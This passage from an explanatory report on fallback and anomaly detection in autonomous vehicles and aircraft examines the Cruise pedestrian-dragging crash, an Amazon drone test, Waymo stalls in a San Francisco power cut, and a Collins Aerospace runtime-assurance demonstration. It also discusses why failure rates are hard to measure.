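On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, tried to reach such a condition in San Francisco with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. A human-driven car in the next lane had hit the pedestrian, who then landed in the robotaxi's path. Koopman assembled the following timeline from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Time from impact | Event |
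|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet ahead, when immediate braking would still avoid contact |
| −0.3 s | The software classifies the pedestrian correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software commands steering and braking because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the collision detector registers a side impact |
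| 1.78 s | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip puts the robotaxi into a degraded mode, and it slows down |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi correctly detected a collision and stopped, but while carrying out its fallback it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, causing severe injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the collision detection software chose between staying put and pulling over out of traffic, based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

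All three are hard to judge right after a crash. The body of the car hid much of the pedestrian from the lidar. According to the technical report, as quoted by The Autopian, inconsistent detections had made the tracked position wrong, so the software placed the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it. The choice of fallback thus depended on the perception system when it was least reliable. The investigators found no faulty hardware or software, so a monitor for broken sensors would not have raised an alarm.

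The wheel-slip check was a conventional monitor with no information about pedestrians, but it ended the dragging, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. It compared what the wheels were doing with how the car should have been moving, without relying on the camera or the lidar. Even so, the car took two seconds after the wheel spin to enter the degraded mode and another three to stop.

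Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without permission from a remote operator. The car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected to its video within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened. Cruise later changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it stopped.

#### Amazon's obstacle test

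Amazon tested the MK30's contingent landing in February 2025 by having an employee fly another drone above it. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 was hovering over a delivery area where testers had deliberately placed a cart. It detected the drone above and descended, as it should, but struck the cart on the way down and came to rest beside it. The MK30 then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt.

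The alarm was correct, and the operator reported no mechanical failure. The manoeuvre avoided one obstacle by moving towards another, and a fallback plan has to rule this out before the robot starts to carry it out. The unplanned climb resembles the second movement of the Cruise robotaxi. Both vehicles had already stopped, and moving again made the outcome worse. After an unexpected impact, a robot should therefore stay stopped until a person, or a sensor that the impact cannot have affected, confirms that the way is clear.

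#### Waymo's stops in the San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a person can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

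Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during a December power outage in San Francisco, according to Waymo data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand. Some of the cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

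The cars had detected a real anomaly, since the lights were out. A single car that waits a few seconds for advice does little harm, but the trouble arose because many cars sent requests at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages of the outage and that requests built up as it continued into the evening.

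Waiting times can rise abruptly once cars request help faster than operators can answer. Suppose 10 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost immediately. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by 5 cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car making a new request waits 15 minutes. Staffing for the average number of requests cannot prevent this, because a power cut, a snowstorm or a bad software update affects the whole fleet at once.

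Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This change should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. At some junctions that day, police officers were directing traffic by hand, so the rule for a four-way stop did not apply.

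Cruise's car moved without requesting help, while Waymo's cars requested it when most of them could probably have moved safely. Requesting help suits situations that are rare, unclear and safe to wait in. A fleet also needs a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, and a second fallback, such as parking at the kerb, if none comes. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo and the city agreed that companies relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

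### Learned detectors outside the laboratory

Most of the alarms described above came from range checks, votes between sensors, or predicted paths. These methods need no training data, and engineers can verify them in ordinary ways. Operators and investigators do not mention a learned OOD detector in their accounts of these cases. However, Waymo does not explain what prompts a request for confirmation, so a learned score could play a part in that decision.

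The closest published example comes from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, in a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxied using a neural network, which estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images to guide the steering. The aim was to keep the aircraft on the pavement with as few unnecessary stops as possible.

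Cofer explains that such a network is hard to approve under aviation rules because developers must show that aircraft software does what its requirements state and has no unintended functions. They normally do this by tracing each part of the code to a requirement and checking that the tests exercise all of the code. Nothing in a neural network's code traces to a requirement in this way.

The demonstration therefore followed ASTM F3269-17, a standard practice for safely bounding the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions". In this form of the Simplex architecture, the neural network is the complex function, and verified monitors trigger the switch to the fallback. The standard's developers hoped that the US aviation regulator would accept the monitors as sufficient, so that companies could update the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. Cofer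 also warns that the monitors and the fallback may be no easier to verify than the network.

Three conventional monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centre line:

- The GPS monitor added up the measured velocity over time, and was the preferred source.
- A computer vision monitor found the centre line by detecting edges and patterns. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the GPS position.
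- An inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It was the last resort.

The inertial monitor came last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30 seconds.

A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commanded the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The manager based this command on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they were correct.

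A fourth monitor, the design's check on its learned component, tested whether the network's input was representative of its training data. Its result allowed the aircraft to recover from a temporary slowdown or halt, but did not start the fallback. In the simulated taxiing experiment of 2023, by contrast, the anomaly score alone triggered the stop.

The Collins arrangement limits the harm from a poor OOD detector. If the detector raises a false alarm, the aircraft stays slow or stationary for longer. If it misses an unfamiliar image, the network regains control too early, but the conventional monitors still measure the distance from the centre line and can intervene again. The arrangement requires GPS or another independent position source, which many robots lack indoors.

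To provoke errors, the engineers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the examples shown, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not state whether the aircraft in these runs was real or simulated, and does not report the number of runs, the false-alarm rate or the miss rate. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but it does not measure the reliability of the learned detector, and the aircraft's safety did not depend on that detector.

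### Why saves are easier to count than misses

Auto GCAS records data about every automatic recovery, and after a save the aircraft is intact and the pilot can describe what happened. A miss, where the system doesn't prevent a crash, may leave only wreckage and several possible causes. Investigators also need a rule for what counts as a miss. If a pilot has switched the system off and then flies into the ground, the system has not malfunctioned, but it has not protected the pilot either.

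The miss rate of Auto GCAS can't be calculated from the number of saves without also knowing the number of misses. With 12 saves, the observed miss rate would be zero if there were no misses and 20 percent if there were three. Even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities. The 98 percent figure may be right, but there are far too few published saves to confirm it.

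Sensor anomalies are harder still to count, because many do no visible harm. A camera may freeze for half a second on an empty road without anybody noticing. Engineers found Ingenuity's timing fault because the helicopter swung violently and sent its flight data to Earth. They might have mistaken the effects of a smaller fault for a slightly rough flight.

Unnecessary stops leave more evidence, but operators rarely publish how many occurred. The table lists the main figures from the cases above and the data needed to turn them into rates.

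| System | Published figures | What a rate would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | 11 or 12 aircraft saved | Crashes it failed to prevent, needless recoveries, flight hours |
| Cruise's collision response | One injury, an estimate of how often the problem could recur | How often the software chose the right response after a collision |
| Waymo in the power cut | Over 7,000 dark signals crossed, nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more | The number of requests, and the share in which the operator's answer changed what the car did |
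| MK30 drones | Individual accidents | Number of flights and landings, contingent landings that were unnecessary |
| Collins taxiing demonstration | Example runs | Number of runs, false alarms and misses |

Dividing Waymo's stops by its crossings would be a mistake, because the stops could have had other causes, such as blocked traffic, and a car could cross several dark signals without asking for help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative told a regulator's conference in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The company did not say how many cars had stalled.

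Official investigations fill only some of the gaps. The NTSB classified the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, although the aviation regulator did. Incidents that end well are therefore less likely to produce a detailed public report, even though such reports would show how often a fallback works. Companies also have reasons to say little after a bad outcome. Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and its handling of the aftermath contributed to the departure of its leaders.

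Cruise's recall report comes closest to giving a published failure rate. After three weeks of simulation and a review of past driving data, the company estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the faulty response. To show with 95 percent confidence that such an event happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without one. For a rate of once in 100 million miles, it would have to drive 300 million. In December 2025, Waymo put its total at more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. Each substantial change to the software or the detector would weaken the evidence from earlier miles, because they were driven with a different version of the system.
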